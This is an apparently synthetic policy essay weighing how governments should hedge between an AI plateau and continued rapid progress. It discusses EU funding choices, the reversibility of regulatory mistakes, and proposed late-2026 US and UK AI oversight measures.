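Winter and Bullock say a clear plateau would make most of their measures redundant, but this seems to concede too much to their critics. Inspectors who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities could also test whether it gives safe medical advice, and incident reports would be as useful for unreliable agents as for powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures for a future in which AI is an ordinary technology. The two camps differ sharply over restricting open models, but they could agree on how to spend most of a first budget.

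Kemp proposed a different hedge to the European Parliament, which was to direct more money to alternatives to generative AI. Most EU programmes, including the €700 million GenAI4EU, help industries adopt it. Some of the alternatives combine a language model's pattern-finding with explicit rules, and others learn by acting in a simulated world. He also favours specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hallucination has fallen since then, which weakens his reasons for expecting a plateau, but his advice doesn't depend on expecting one. A new method would be most valuable if language models did stall, and a good protein model is useful either way. The risk is that officials back the wrong alternatives.

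### Which mistake is easier to undo?

If a government prepares for a surge in AI progress that never comes, it can close an office or let a budget lapse within a year or two, but it can't recover the money it spent on chips. It may also struggle to repeal restrictions, because laws tend to stay in place once companies and agencies have adapted to them. An expiry date would help, because a rule that no longer had a purpose would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

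The opposite mistake is to assume a stall that doesn't come. A government that had planned only for the bust in GO-Science's first slow scenario would have expected investors to pull out in 2025, when spending in fact rose sharply. It could have changed its mind quickly, but it would still have lacked inspectors, reports from developers and legal powers. It would probably have acted in a hurry, with less targeted rules than it needed. Some consequences would be permanent, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model that nobody had tested.

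Governments should lean towards preparing for further progress when a measure is cheap and slow to build, and hold back when it is expensive or hard to repeal. They can build power plants and computing centres in stages, and write strict limits that apply only if models pass a stated test.

Even a government that correctly identified a plateau could be unprepared for it to end. Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a lull would make politicians complacent and discredit people who had predicted rapid progress. Meanwhile, computing would keep getting cheaper and businesses would connect AI to more of their systems. When progress resumed, it could be sudden, and a faulty new model could reach millions of users at once.

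The part about computing may be overstated. Chips do about 26% more work per watt each year, so after a five-year pause the same electricity could power roughly three times as much computing, but a plateau would probably also reduce orders for new chips. The part about adoption seems right. Early chatbots' mistakes did little damage because few people relied on them, but many people would rely on the first new model after a plateau, so its mistakes could do more.

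### The proposals of late 2026

Three US bills on advanced AI had been proposed by 4 December, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act depends least on continued AI progress. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original version in July. Lori Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so it would lose much of its value if new models stopped bringing new dangers.

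The SAFE AI Act includes both kinds of measure. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. The Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would be useful with today's models. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which matters only if they are growing.

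Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The delay would be harmless if AI stopped improving. But agents reportedly now succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person a week. If the length of task they can manage kept doubling every four to seven months, it would reach between six weeks and five months by the time the main rules applied.

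The White House has moved faster on outside safety audits, which would be useful whether or not AI plateaus. Its SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

Britain's proposals are less specific. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Most of these measures would suit a plateau as well as rapid progress. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so binding rules on the errors of models already in use may not come soon.
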